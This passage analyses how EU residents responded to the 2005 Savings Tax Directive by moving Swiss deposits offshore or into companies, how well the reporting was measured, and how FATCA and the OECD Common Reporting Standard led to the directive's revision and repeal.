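Johannesen then looked for the missing money in other countries' banks. He had figures on depositors' home countries for banks in 30 countries and territories, but only two of these, Macao and Panama, were offshore centres without a savings agreement. One statistical method puts the rise in EU residents' deposits there at 280 to 340 per cent, while the other puts it at 16 to 38 per cent, which could be due to chance.

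The estimates differ so much because the method that produces the lower ones drops every case in which a country's residents had no deposits. Residents of several EU countries had nothing in Macao or Panama before the directive and hundreds of millions of dollars there around its start. Dropping such cases removes the clearest examples of new money arriving, so the higher estimates are more believable. Even the higher estimates represent much less money than the other centres had lost, because the rise started from a very small base.

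The rest could have gone to places for which he had no such figures, such as Singapore and Hong Kong. Singapore's banks held $141 billion of foreign non-bank deposits in 2004, compared with $331 billion in Switzerland. The figures do cover other countries outside the directive, such as the United States and Canada. EU residents' deposits there rose by 32 to 39 per cent according to the method that keeps the zeros, but the other method shows no clear change. In ordinary participating countries such as Germany and France, nearly all the estimates are close to zero. Few evaders are likely to have kept their money there before the directive.

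### Panamanian owners of Swiss accounts

If savers transferred their accounts to Panamanian companies, deposits in Switzerland recorded as Panamanian should have risen. Johannesen tested this by comparing Panamanian deposits in Switzerland with Panamanian deposits in countries outside the directive. He could not compare EU residents with other foreigners, because a Panamanian company's account is recorded as Panamanian whoever owns the company.

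Relative to the others, the Swiss deposits rose by 129 per cent by one method and 77 per cent by the other. He also compared Panama with other offshore centres, because offshore companies in general might have started to prefer Swiss banks at that time, and estimated a rise of 64 to 98 per cent. Some of the Panamanian companies belonged to people outside the EU, who had no reason to react, so the increase among EU-owned companies was probably larger.

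Johannesen found no such rise for the British Virgin Islands, the other main place where clients of Swiss banks set up companies. Unlike Panama, the islands had savings agreements with the EU's member states. A company there would still have put a Swiss account outside the tax, but savers may have preferred a country without such agreements. Johannesen does not explain the difference between the two places. Because of that difference, the Panamanian figures cannot be generalized to all offshore companies.

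### How much money came home

Tax offices would have gained from the fall in Swiss deposits if savers had brought the money home and declared it. Johannesen had no direct figures on whether they did, so he used the differences between home tax rates. Greece taxed interest at 10 per cent in 2005, so a Greek saver who brought money home paid 5 percentage points less than under the 15 per cent Swiss withholding tax, leaving aside any bill for earlier years. A Dane in the top bracket paid up to 47 per cent at home, or 32 points more than under the withholding tax. If most of the money had gone home, Greek deposits should have fallen much more than Danish ones. If savers had hidden it elsewhere, the falls should have been similar, because they all escaped the same 15 per cent tax.

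Johannesen's simplest estimate is that deposits fell by 40 per cent where the home tax rate was 10 per cent, and by 33 per cent where it was 47 per cent. When he divided the countries at the middle rate of 27 per cent, deposits fell by about 36 per cent in the low-tax group and 35 per cent in the high-tax group. None of the differences is statistically significant, and he concludes that repatriation played a limited role.

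However, this test covered only about 25 countries, so it could detect only a large difference. Using the statistical method he trusts more for Macao and Panama, he estimates a fall of 40 per cent at the Greek tax rate and only 20 to 24 per cent at the Danish rate. Some savers in low-tax countries may have brought money home. But savers facing Danish rates had a strong tax reason not to, so repatriation is a poor explanation for the estimated fall of 20 to 33 per cent among them.

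Savers could also start complying without moving their money, by authorising the Swiss bank to report the interest. On average across the fifteen older member states, savers had 6 per cent of their Swiss interest reported in 2005 and 11 per cent in 2007. This increase is small beside the fall in deposits, and some of these savers had presumably declared the interest all along. Part of the fall came from savers who bought shares or structured products, which the deposit figures do not include.

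### The owners behind the companies

The Swiss National Bank's figures on fiduciary deposits provide separate evidence of transfers to companies. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille divided the owners into residents of the EU, of tax havens and of other countries. Just before the directive, EU residents directly held about 25 per cent of these deposits, and haven residents held about half. In 2005 the EU share fell to 15 per cent and the share of the other countries rose from 25.5 to 27 per cent, so the havens' share must have risen by about 8.5 points. The gap between the EU and the other non-haven countries lasted until at least 2013.

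Martínez-Toledano and Roussille conclude that EU residents had transferred their accounts to companies in havens. The shares alone do not quite prove this, because withdrawals by EU residents would also have raised everyone else's share. If EU residents had only withdrawn money, and nobody else's deposits had changed, the share held by the other non-haven countries would have risen to about 29 per cent. If they had only transferred accounts to companies, the share would have stayed at 25.5 per cent. The actual share was 27 per cent, a little under halfway between the two, which suggests that savers did both. This estimate is rough, because deposits from different parts of the world were also growing at different speeds.

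Custody accounts, in which banks hold customers' bonds, shares and fund units, show the same change. They contained about 90 per cent of foreigners' wealth in Swiss banks. When a saver transfers one to a company, the Swiss National Bank counts its owner as an institutional investor rather than a private customer. The share of foreigners' holdings in private customers' names fell by 4 percentage points between March and September 2005, compared with a usual decline of about 2 points a year. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille estimate a fall of 7 points for EU residents alone, assuming the share for other foreigners kept declining at its usual pace. This evidence is weaker than that from fiduciary deposits, because the statistics combine all foreigners and the share was already falling.

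Caruana-Galizia and Caruana-Galizia (2016), in *Offshore financial activity and tax policy*, studied the companies and other offshore entities themselves, using records leaked in 2013 from Portcullis TrustNet and Commonwealth Trust Limited, two firms that set up such entities for clients. Growth in entities with EU owners slowed immediately after July 2005, while growth in those with other owners stayed stable. They also found that non-EU owners replaced EU owners, and that there was a shift from offshore centres that took part in the directive to centres that did not.

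The slowdown is consistent with the increase in Panamanian-owned deposits if savers who bought companies to hold their accounts named a person or another company outside the EU as the owner. If they had named themselves, the number of companies with EU owners should have increased. But the directive gave them little reason to hide their ownership, because a bank did not have to look for the individual behind a company. They may have expected stricter rules, or wanted more secrecy for other reasons. Some savers may also have stopped buying offshore companies altogether, which would fit the slowdown equally well if it were the only evidence.

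*Paradise leaked*, an analysis of leaked offshore records, describes further limits of such data. The records do not distinguish legal from illegal uses of an offshore company, and they contain no financial transactions. They also come from particular firms, whose clients are unlikely to be typical. The records can therefore support the view that owners rearranged their affairs around July 2005, but they cannot show how much money was involved.

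The European Commission used the public BIS figures to show how common offshore account holders were. Between 2000 and 2010, customers in offshore jurisdictions held on average 35 per cent of the cross-border non-bank deposits recorded in the member states and the savings-agreement jurisdictions together. In the savings-agreement jurisdictions alone, their share peaked at 65 per cent in 2007. The Commission names only Switzerland and Guernsey among these jurisdictions as having agreed to publish a full breakdown of their depositors' countries, so the peak presumably describes mainly those two. The largest shares of Swiss fiduciary deposits were 16 per cent, held by customers in a group of West Indian islands that includes the British Virgin Islands, and 9 per cent, held by customers in Panama.

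The European Commission assumed that most of these offshore customers were intermediary entities, not individuals or industrial companies. That is reasonable for places with few inhabitants and little industry, but not every intermediary entity hides a tax evader. Some may be investment funds, which are common in the Cayman Islands. The 35 per cent average also includes more than five years before the directive applied. It shows that a rule covering only individuals would miss a large part of the deposits, but not how much of that part belonged to savers avoiding the directive.

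These bank statistics do not show who owned the companies. To estimate the total wealth EU residents held in Switzerland, Martínez-Toledano and Roussille had to assume what share of the havens' deposits belonged to EU residents. They raised the assumed share to as much as 70 per cent from 2005 onward. If the real share was lower, their estimate is too high.

Banks often knew the owners, because anti-money-laundering rules required them to identify the people behind corporate customers. But when the Commission asked member states how far they applied this information to savings income, only nine referred to specific duties to use it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2012). A bank could therefore have the Lyon saver on file as the owner of a Panamanian company and still not have to report the interest. In 2008 the Commission proposed requiring banks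 to use this ownership information.

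## Checking whether the directive worked

Governments could judge the directive by whether banks delivered the reports they owed, whether home states collected more tax, and whether savers stopped hiding money. Success on one measure did not guarantee success on the others. If the man in Cologne had moved his Strasbourg deposit to Singapore in June 2005, the French bank could have reported every payment correctly, and Germany would still have received no report on his money. Even if he had left it in Strasbourg, Germany could have received his record every year and collected no tax on the interest because nobody compared the record with his tax return.

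Article 18 required the European Commission to review the directive every three years, but governments took almost that long to agree on what to count. On 12 May 2008, the Council listed the statistics that states should supply. The list covered the amounts banks reported, the withholding tax states passed on, and the numbers of savers and paying agents. It left out the extra tax that home states collected because of the reports. For its first review, published that September, the Commission had 2006 figures from 16 member states and 2005 figures from only eight.

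### Totals that mixed interest with sale proceeds

The second review, in 2012, had much fuller figures. In billions of euros, the member states reported the following amounts to each other.

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported amounts | 12.3 | 38.9 | 16.7 | 9.9 |
| Interest and fund distributions only | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The totals varied so much mainly because they included the proceeds of selling bonds and fund units. A saver who sold €100,000 of fund units and bought them back four times in a year could add €400,000 to the total, even if he had earned only €3,000. Britain alone reported €24.4 billion in 2007, and €23.4 billion of that was sale proceeds reported to Germany. Some states may also have reported the whole sale price in one year and only the gain in another.

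Hemmelgarn and Nicodème found that a country could report two very different totals for the same year. For 2006, Denmark reported €1.2 million as a single sum and €415 million when it split the sum by type of income. They also suggest that Luxembourg's totals, which came from savers who authorised their banks to report, were large because Germany had offered tax evaders an amnesty from the end of 2003 to April 2005. Germans who had declared their Luxembourg accounts under the amnesty had nothing more to lose from a report.

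The figures for interest look steadier, partly because a jump in Italy's figure happened to offset declines elsewhere. Italy's figure rose from €84 million in 2008 to €803 million in 2009, while Ireland, which had reported €291 million for 2008, supplied nothing for 2009. Without those two countries, reported interest fell by about a quarter, and Luxembourg accounted for two-thirds of the fall. Lower interest rates explain some of the fall but not Italy's increase, and the Commission had no explanation for many of the other changes either.

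In principle, anyone could have checked the reports by comparing what one state said it had sent with what the others said they had received. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème note that the two sets of figures did not yet match, and Sweden never told the Commission what it had sent. The withholding tax was easier to check. For 2006, the withholding states and territories said they had passed on €553 million, and the amounts the home states said they had received add up to about €529 million.

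### Comparing reports with bank deposits

To find out whether banks were reporting everything they should, the Commission needed a figure that did not come from the reports. It used the European Central Bank's monthly data on deposits that euro-area households held in other member states. For each state, it multiplied the balance of each type of deposit by the interest rate for that type, and chose a low rate where it had to guess. It then calculated

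coverage = interest reported ÷ (deposits × interest rate)

If households from other euro-area countries held €1 billion in a state's banks at 2 per cent interest, they should have earned €20 million. If the state reported €13 million to those countries, its coverage was 65 per cent. For the withholding states, the Commission compared the tax they passed on with the tax due on the estimated interest.

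A state that reported fully should have scored well above 100 per cent, because the reports also covered interest on bonds. The Commission's benchmark of 70 per cent was therefore lenient. Seven of the 27 member states averaged below it over 2006 to 2009: Britain (13 per cent), Portugal (27), Romania (36), Cyprus (47), Lithuania (56), France (60) and Bulgaria (65). Four more averaged between 70 and 100 per cent. Portugal improved from 2 per cent in 2006 to 75 per cent in 2009, so its average understates its later reporting.

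Britain's result matters most, because Britain and Luxembourg held the largest deposits of this kind. The Commission recalculated it assuming that overnight deposits and repurchase agreements in Britain earned no interest. Coverage was still only 65 per cent in the best year and between 15 and 22 per cent in the other three. Part of the gap may come from the deposit data, since some central banks only estimated how much of the money belonged to households. But that estimate would have to be badly wrong to explain a score of 13 per cent, so British banks were probably failing to report a lot of interest.

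High scores are less informative than low ones. Italy averaged 959 per cent and Sweden 4,733 per cent, which deposit interest alone cannot explain. A state could report large amounts of bond interest, miss half of its deposits and still pass. The withholding states' figures also included tax on sale proceeds, which raised their scores.

The test also could not detect avoidance. When a saver moved a deposit to Singapore or transferred it to a company, the money disappeared from both the household deposits and the reports, so coverage stayed the same. Even full coverage would have shown only that banks were reporting the accounts savers had left in their own names.

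Most governments relied on banks to follow the official guidance, although they could audit and penalise them. The European Commission proposed that each state do the following:

- keep a register of its paying agents, so that it would notice if one sent nothing
- investigate large changes from year to year in the amounts and the number of savers reported
- work with other states on auditing banks' systems
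- compare the reports with outside figures, such as national deposit statistics

These measures were modest, and governments could have taken them much earlier. The central bank's deposit series began in 2003, so governments could have run a coverage test on the first reports in 2006. The Commission did not discuss its method with them until September 2011.

### From records to tax

A report was useful only if the home tax office could identify the person it described. Tax offices told the Commission that missing tax identification numbers were a major reason they could not use some records. Banks also did not always supply the date and place of birth correctly. About half of the member states checked the content of their banks' reports before sending them abroad, although the Commission had recommended such checks since 2006. Most states that received poor data had not complained to the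 sender.

The states were nevertheless satisfied with the system overall. They said the common format and procedures had clearly improved the data, which were much better than what they received under bilateral treaties. Many preferred an incomplete record to none, because they could still try to match it with their own files.

Much less is known about how much tax the reports brought in. Most of the tax offices that answered the Commission's 2011 questionnaire had used the data to audit taxpayers, but only a few, including Austria, Belgium, Germany and Hungary, could say how many audits they had done. Most of the others knew neither the number nor the results. Most offices also either had not used the reports to investigate where the savings came from or did not know whether their auditors had. Without that investigation, they could miss a lot of tax. In the earlier dentist example, a year's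 interest was worth €1,200 in tax, but the undeclared income behind the deposit was worth €40,000.

The Commission also asked whether taxpayers had begun to declare more foreign interest. Most states had not measured this, but the few that had measured it reported positive results. Measurement was difficult partly because many tax offices' systems did not separate the interest the directive covered from other income. Denmark checked samples of taxpayers instead. Other countries could similarly have drawn a random sample of the people named in the first reports and checked whether those people had declared the same accounts in 2004, before any bank reported them. That would have given each country a baseline for later years.

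### Why the first evaluation found no effect

In 2009 Hemmelgarn and Nicodème concluded that the directive had "no measurable effects" on the investments it covered. Johannesen later estimated that it had cut EU residents' Swiss deposits by 30 to 40 per cent relative to those of other foreigners. Both studies used deposit data from the Bank for International Settlements, so their results differ mainly because they grouped and compared the figures differently.

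Hemmelgarn and Nicodème combined the countries where EU residents held deposits into three groups: those that withheld tax, those that reported, and those outside the directive. This made a large change in one country hard to see. If Swiss banks held a fifth of the withholding group's deposits and lost 35 per cent of them, the group would lose only 7 per cent. The group outside the directive consisted of countries such as the United States, Japan and Canada, because Singapore and Macao had not agreed to release their figures. Two breaks in the American series further distorted that group's figures.

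They did compare these deposits with deposits held by banks, which the directive did not cover. But unlike Johannesen, they did not compare EU residents with depositors from outside the EU to estimate how EU residents' deposits would have changed without the tax.

Hemmelgarn and Nicodème did see one sign of a reaction. The withholding group's share of EU residents' foreign deposits fell from 35.0 per cent in mid-2003 to 29.3 per cent in mid-2005, then stayed level. They noted that savers might have moved their money early to avoid the new rules, but they could not separate this from other causes.

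Their statistical tests used different data, on the interest that households received from all countries, including their own. The data ended in 2006 and so covered at most two years of the directive. When the tests allowed for each country's population, the directive appeared to have raised households' interest income by about 41 per cent, which is not believable for a law on foreign accounts. When they allowed for national income instead, the estimate was negative and statistically insignificant. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème reported this instability, and their result is best read as a failure to measure the directive's effect, not as evidence that it had none.

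The Commission's staff used an early version of Johannesen's study to repeat his comparison of EU and other depositors in nine countries. They found the same pattern in Switzerland, Britain and France, no clear pattern in Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and the opposite pattern in Austria, Ireland and Belgium. The original pattern also appeared in the nine countries combined. The staff objected that many of the deposits belonged to companies, which the directive did not affect, but including these deposits should have made the fall look smaller. The mixed results elsewhere do little to weaken the Swiss finding, because tax evaders had less reason to use an ordinary German or Irish bank.

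The central bank's data on household deposits exclude companies, but they have other problems. Between 2003 and mid-2006, deposits by households from other euro-area countries almost halved in a group of eight member states that included Luxembourg, Germany and France, but rose by 62 per cent in Britain, Ireland and Denmark. Some savers may have moved money to Britain because they noticed that its banks reported little. But British deposits also paid about 4.6 per cent interest in 2005, compared with 2.4 per cent in the euro area, and that alone was enough reason to move money there.

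### Evidence from securities

In *How Effective is the European Union's Savings Tax Directive?*, Rixen and Schwarz (2012) used data for four member states to study investors' holdings of securities. They found that investors adapted before July 2005, and that more of them switched from bonds to shares in the same country than moved money outside the directive's area. Both findings fit the Swiss evidence on portfolios.

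They also found that countries with a withholding tax did not lose portfolio capital, while reporting countries lost some relative to countries outside the directive. This seems to conflict with Johannesen's results for Switzerland and Luxembourg, but he counted deposits. A Luxembourg bank could lose a client's deposit while a Luxembourg investment fund gained the money. The Commission, however, used the International Monetary Fund's survey of securities holdings and found that individuals in most of the states it examined had increased their investments in the reporting countries. Both findings can be true, because investments in a country can grow and still fall behind investments elsewhere.

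The four countries also differed a good deal. French investors reacted strongly, but Rixen and Schwarz found no evidence of cross-border evasion by Italians. They suggest this may be because Italy had no automatic reporting of capital income at home, so Italian savers had less need of a foreign bank to hide interest from the tax office. But many Italians clearly did hide money abroad. An amnesty in 2001 brought back about €60 billion, and Italy received 29 per cent of the withholding tax that states shared for 2009. The lack of evidence therefore reflects the limits of securities data more than the honesty of Italian savers.

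### How much Swiss wealth the directive reached

Martínez-Toledano and Roussille estimated what share of EU residents' wealth in Swiss banks the directive reached, either because the bank withheld tax or because the owner declared the account. The share was about 8 per cent in 2006 and still only 10 per cent in 2010. It then rose to 12 per cent in 2011, 17 per cent in 2012 and 27 per cent in 2013. Most of the increase came from declarations.

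The Swiss authorities published the interest but not the size of the accounts, so Martínez-Toledano and Roussille estimated the size by dividing the interest by an assumed rate of return. For 2013 the rate was 2.1 per cent, based on two American bond funds, so they counted €1,000 of savings for every €21 of interest. They then added an estimate of shares and other assets, assuming that people who declared their interest had declared these too. They compared the total with their estimate of all EU-owned wealth in Switzerland, about $1,300 billion in 2013.

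The estimated share for 2013 depends heavily on the assumed return. A return of 2.1 per cent gives a share of 27 per cent. If the accounts earned 1.4 per cent, the same interest would imply 50 per cent more wealth, and the share would be about 40 per cent. If they earned 3.15 per cent, it would be 18 per cent. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille think 2.1 per cent is probably too low, because wealthy clients look for higher returns, so they regard 27 per cent as an upper limit.

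They describe the other 73 per cent as undeclared and untaxed, which is more than the data show. A French resident who owned only shares in Zurich and declared every dividend in France would not appear in the directive's statistics. The estimate shows that the directive did not cover most of the wealth, but some of that wealth belonged to people who were paying their taxes.

### What made savers declare

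The rise in declarations coincided with a higher withholding tax, amnesties in several home countries, and new treaties under which Switzerland answered requests about particular taxpayers. To compare these influences, Martínez-Toledano and Roussille start with a simple model of the evader's choice. A saver with a hidden account declares it if

t + F < p × (t + C) + (1 − p) × w × s

where t is the home tax rate, F is the penalty for coming forward, C is the penalty if the tax office catches him, p is the chance that it does, w is the withholding rate, and s is the share of his offshore income that the withholding tax reaches. All the rates and penalties are percentages of his income from the account.

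Suppose a saver's home tax rate is 25 per cent, the penalties are 15 per cent for coming forward and 40 per cent if caught, the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, and the withholding rate is 35 per cent on all his income. Declaring costs him 40 per cent and hiding costs 36.5 per cent on average, so he hides. A treaty that doubles the chance of discovery raises the cost of hiding to only 38 per cent, so he still hides. An amnesty that cancels the penalty cuts the cost of declaring to 25 per cent, and he comes forward. But if he has arranged for the withholding tax to apply to only a fifth of his income, hiding costs about 10 per cent, and he keeps hiding even with the amnesty.

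Martínez-Toledano and Roussille then estimated how each policy affected the share of interest that was declared, out of all the interest that Swiss banks either reported or taxed, using data for 25 countries from 2006 to 2013. The second column of estimates uses a logarithmic scale that keeps the predicted share between 0 and 100 per cent.

| Policy | Change in declared share, in percentage points | Effect on the logarithmic scale |
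|---|---|---|
| Raising the withholding rate from 15 to 35 per cent | 17 | 1.75 |
| Permanent disclosure programme | 11 | 0.96 |
| Temporary amnesty | 8 | 0.67 |
| Treaty on exchange on request | 10 | 0.54 |

Martínez-Toledano and Roussille conclude that money was the main motive for declaring and that treaties mattered least. Their estimates support the first conclusion better than the second. In percentage points, a treaty had a slightly larger effect than a temporary amnesty, and on the logarithmic scale the difference is well within the margin of error. Among temporary amnesties, only those that waived all penalties had a clear effect. When the researchers allowed for a general upward trend in declarations, the effect of treaties disappeared and that of temporary amnesties was no longer statistically significant.

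The estimate for the withholding rate has weaknesses too. The rate was the same for every country at any given time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in the same years. When the study controlled for each year separately, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The declared share can also rise without anyone declaring more. If savers declare €10 million of interest and pay withholding tax on €90 million, the declared share is 10 per cent. If those paying the tax then move half of their savings into shares or companies, the declared share rises to 18 per cent. Something like this probably happened, because the study also found that EU residents' deposits in Switzerland fell as the withholding rate rose relative to home tax rates.

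Savers who declared mostly had modest accounts by the standards of Swiss private banking. The average account held about €49,000 for French savers and €210,000 for Germans, and in most countries the average was below the average financial wealth of the richest 1 per cent. This fits the model, since wealthier clients could more easily pay for a company or an adviser to help them avoid the tax.

The finding on treaties applies only to exchange on request, which barely raised the chance of discovery for someone the tax office did not already suspect. In the example, a report that made discovery certain would raise the cost of hiding to 65 per cent, and the saver would come forward without an amnesty. Swiss clients did much the same in 2016, the last year before automatic exchange began, when declarations rose almost sixfold.

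## Widening the rules and replacing them

In its first three-yearly review, in September 2008, the European Commission concluded that the directive had been effective "within the limits set by its scope", and two months later it proposed widening that scope. The Council took more than five years to adopt the changes. By then the EU's leaders had chosen a broader system to replace the directive, and no bank had to apply the amended version.

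### The repairs proposed in 2008

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive amending Directive 2003/48/EC*, published on 13 November 2008, addressed the known gaps one by one. The Council of the European Union changed several of the proposed fixes before adopting *Council Directive 2014/48/EU* (2014).

| Gap | Proposal of November 2008 | Text of March 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| A company or trust outside the EU owns the account | The bank reports the individual behind it, if the entity is of a listed type in a listed place | The same duty for any untaxed entity outside the EU and the savings agreements, with the list only as a guide |
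| Untaxed bodies inside the EU | The body itself reports all the interest it receives, whoever pays it | Much the same |
| Structured products | Covered if the issuer sets the terms of the return at the start and guarantees at least 95% of the capital | Covered if the issuer guarantees 95% of the capital, or if at least 95% of the income is linked to interest |
| Life insurance | Covered if the return depends wholly on interest and the insured risk is below 5% of the capital | Covered if the return is guaranteed or more than 40% linked to interest (25% from 2016) |
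| Funds that are not UCITS | Covered if registered in any member state | Extended to funds from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein |

The first repair was a look-through, a duty to identify the individual behind a company or trust and treat a payment to it as made to that person. Under the proposal, if the man in Cologne had transferred his Strasbourg account to a Panamanian company, the French bank would have used its anti-money-laundering records to identify him and reported the €6,000 of interest to Germany as his.

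The Commission did not want banks to look through every company because it thought this would be disproportionate inside the EU, where several businesses in one chain of payments might all have had to report the same interest. For untaxed bodies such as the investment club, it proposed moving the reporting duty from the bank to the body itself. A French bank would no longer have had to guess how Germany taxed the club, because an annex would have listed the main types of untaxed body in each country. The club would also have had to report interest from a bank in Singapore, which the 2003 rule did not clearly require. If nobody was yet entitled to a trust's income, the people who had put assets into it would have counted as the owners.

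Other changes dealt with the quality of the reports. Banks would have had to separate interest from sale proceeds and to state whether the amount reported for a joint account holder was the full amount or that holder's share. They would also have had to use the most recent address in their records.

Each new definition still left some products just outside it. A structured product that guaranteed 94 per cent of the capital would have escaped the rules, as would a life insurance policy that earned a tenth of its return from shares. The Council's 40 per cent test covered the insurance policy but not the structured product. The Commission also exempted securities issued and policies taken out before 1 December 2008, so that issuers and insurers could keep track of which ones were covered. That date was only 18 days after the proposal, which gave firms little time to create new exempt products,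 whereas in 2000 ministers had given issuers about three months.

The proposal did not close the simplest way around the rules, which was to buy ordinary shares. Some member states wanted to cover all investment income, but the Commission found that this view was "not widely shared". The proposal also kept the withholding tax for Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg.

### Five years of vetoes

The European Parliament approved an opinion in April 2009 by 351 votes to 27. It wanted the end date for withholding, and it wanted the withholding states to keep 10 per cent of the revenue instead of 25. It also asked the Commission to consider covering dividends and payments to all companies. Ministers discussed the proposal in 2009, 2010 and 2011 without adopting it.

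Luxembourg and Austria were also blocking the Commission's mandate to negotiate with Switzerland and the four small states. In November 2012 finance ministers again failed to agree on the mandate, and Cyprus, which was chairing their meetings, referred it to the heads of government, according to Agence Europe's *Work on tax on savings at deadlock* (2012).

In April 2013 Luxembourg's prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, announced that the country's banks would report interest payments from January 2015. His government had been holding up the talks with Switzerland to protect Luxembourg's own exception. Once it had decided to report, it needed Switzerland to report as well, or its banks' clients could move their money to Zurich.

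On 14 May the two governments therefore let the Commission start negotiating, provided that the mandate explicitly required the five countries to accept automatic exchange. They still refused to approve the revised directive until the five had at least agreed to its rules (Agence Europe's *Savings tax directive still blocked* (2013)). In November the other 26 member states were ready to adopt it, but Luxembourg's finance minister, Luc Frieden, wanted strict pledges from the five and a detailed timetable. Austria's finance minister, Maria Fekter, also called for a register of the people who ultimately owned funds invested abroad (Agence Europe's *Luxembourg and Austria still vetoing savings directive* (2013)). Another attempt to adopt the directive failed on 10 December. Radcliffe wrote in Tax Journal that Luxembourg's main concern was capital flight.

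Luxembourg again refused to agree on 11 March 2014. DW's *EU tax evasion reform stalled* (2014) reported that Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, was confident Luxembourg would give way and was not worried by a four-week delay. Nine days later, at a summit, Luxembourg and Austria dropped their vetoes. Agence Europe's *Luxembourg and Austria give green light to savings directive* (2014) reported that Luxembourg had received "sufficient guarantees".

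These guarantees were weaker than the terms Frieden had set. A Dutch tax advisers' newsletter, *Breakthrough in EU Savings Tax revision* (2014), attributes the breakthrough to an understanding between the Commission and the five countries that automatic exchange would be the new standard. But the summit's conclusions, quoted by the Council of the European Union (2014), still called on the five "to commit fully" to it, so they had not yet fully committed. By then the Swiss government had adopted a mandate for talks with the EU, and Luxembourg's new prime minister, Xavier Bettel, had already softened the condition. The demand for equal treatment explains why the last step took from May 2013 to March 2014, but not why Luxembourg had accepted reporting in the first place.

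### The American law

Hakelberg (2014), in *The Power Politics of International Tax Cooperation*, attributes that decision to the United States. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report the balances and income of their American clients. If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30 per cent of certain payments to it. A Luxembourg bank that received $10 million a year in interest on American bonds could lose $3 million a year. The law also covered the proceeds of selling some American investments. The EU had never had a comparable penalty for a bank or country that refused to report.

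FATCA covered only American taxpayers, but EU law extended its effect. Under Article 19 of the EU's 2011 directive on cooperation between tax authorities, a member state that cooperated more widely with a non-EU country than the directive required could not refuse the same cooperation to another member state. Once Luxembourg automatically sent account data to the United States, Germany, for example, could demand the same. The finance ministers of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain wrote to the Commission asking for Article 19 to be applied effectively, and Juncker made his announcement the next day. He told his parliament that "the Americans do not leave us a choice", and that Luxembourg could not refuse Europeans what it conceded to Washington.

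Hakelberg also checks whether conditions within Luxembourg could explain the change. Its public debt was 21 per cent of its yearly output, against 82 per cent in Germany, so it had no pressing need for tax revenue. Its banks' assets were about 24 times its yearly output, against about three times in Germany, so it had as much reason as ever to protect their foreign business. Its ministers still described the withholding tax as the better system.

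Juncker had an obvious motive to blame Washington for an unpopular concession, so his words alone are not conclusive. But the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/107/EU* (2014), which states in its preamble that member states with FATCA agreements were, or soon would be, obliged to offer each other the same cooperation, supports his account. The argument fits Austria less well, because Austria was still negotiating its agreement with the United States in early 2014. But once Luxembourg had given in, Austria would have been the only member state defending bank secrecy, and it would face the same obligation as soon as it signed.

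FATCA did not work immediately, and Luxembourg and Austria kept blocking the Swiss mandate for more than two years after Congress passed it. In April 2012, Switzerland was still signing agreements that offered a withholding tax in place of reporting. Under its agreement with Austria, Swiss banks would collect a one-off payment of 15 to 38 per cent to settle past taxes and then withhold tax at 25 per cent, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council adopts dispatch on withholding tax agreement with Austria* (2012). This changed after the five large EU states agreed with Washington in 2012 to exchange FATCA data in both directions and began to build a wider system on those agreements.

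The bank scandals of 2008 and 2009 had a less direct effect. In February 2008 German investigators began using client data copied from LGT, a Liechtenstein bank, and a year later the Swiss bank UBS paid $780 million to settle American charges that it had helped clients hide accounts. In its 2008 review, the Commission cited recent evasion cases in non-EU countries that were already cooperating on savings tax to argue for clearer rules on untaxed bodies. The UBS case also helped bring about FATCA. But the scandals alone did not persuade Luxembourg or Austria, which vetoed the new rules for years afterwards.

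The same is true of the G20. At its London summit in April 2009, it declared that the era of banking secrecy was over, but the standard it enforced at the time was exchange on request. It asked the OECD for a common standard on automatic exchange only in September 2013, after Luxembourg had announced its switch. The G20 contributed mainly by making Switzerland's eventual participation likely, which reduced what Luxembourg and Austria stood to lose. The Swiss government accepted in August 2013 that automatic exchange would become the global standard. Hakelberg attributes this to Switzerland's own FATCA agreement.

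FATCA therefore best explains Luxembourg's change of policy, but the American demand became a European one only because of the EU clause and the five large states. FATCA cannot explain Belgium's change, because Belgium started reporting on 1 January 2010, before Congress had passed the law. Hakelberg notes that Belgium had never preferred the withholding tax for its own sake and had followed Luxembourg because their capital markets were closely linked.

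### Adopted and never applied

The Council adopted the revised Savings Directive on 24 March 2014, five years and four months after the Commission proposed it. Algirdas Šemeta, the tax commissioner, called the unblocking of the law "politically symbolic" (quoted in Tax Justice Network, *EU Savings Tax Directive moves forwards*, 2014). At a meeting three days before the adoption, the heads of government had asked for it and decided that the EU would use the OECD's new standard for automatic exchange within its borders.

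The OECD released the main parts of that standard, the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), in February 2014 and the full text in July. On 9 December the Council wrote it into EU law with Directive 2014/107/EU, which amended the 2011 directive that contained the clause on wider cooperation. Most member states had to apply the CRS from 1 January 2016 and exchange the first data by September 2017. The revised Savings Directive would not have applied until January 2017, a year after the CRS had replaced nearly all of it.

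Keeping both would have meant two sets of identity checks and two reporting systems for largely the same accounts. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive repealing Council Directive 2003/48/EC* (2015) records that the financial industry asked for a single system. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2015/2060* (2015), adopted on 10 November 2015, repealed the Savings Directive from 1 January 2016 and released member states from putting the 2014 amendments into national law. Banks and tax authorities still had to deliver the reports for 2015.

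The repeal also ended the last withholding tax inside the EU. Luxembourg had switched to reporting on 1 January 2015, as Juncker had promised. Austria never switched to reporting under the Savings Directive. It got an extra year to introduce the CRS, on the grounds of "structural differences", and kept withholding until 31 December 2016. But it agreed to report a year early on accounts opened in the last three months of 2016.

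### From interest payments to whole accounts

The CRS dropped the attempt to separate interest from everything that resembled it.

| | Savings Directive as applied | CRS in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Income reported | Interest and some income from funds | Interest, dividends, other investment income and sale proceeds |
| Balances | Not reported | Reported each year, including the cash value of insurance policies |
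| Owners | Individuals | Individuals and entities |
| Companies and trusts | Only some untaxed bodies, which had to report their own members | Look-through to the individuals who control passive entities |
| Alternative to reporting | Withholding tax in some states | None |
| Jurisdictions | 40 at the start | 94 committed by about 2015 |
| Deadline for exchange | Six months after the tax year | Nine months after the calendar year |

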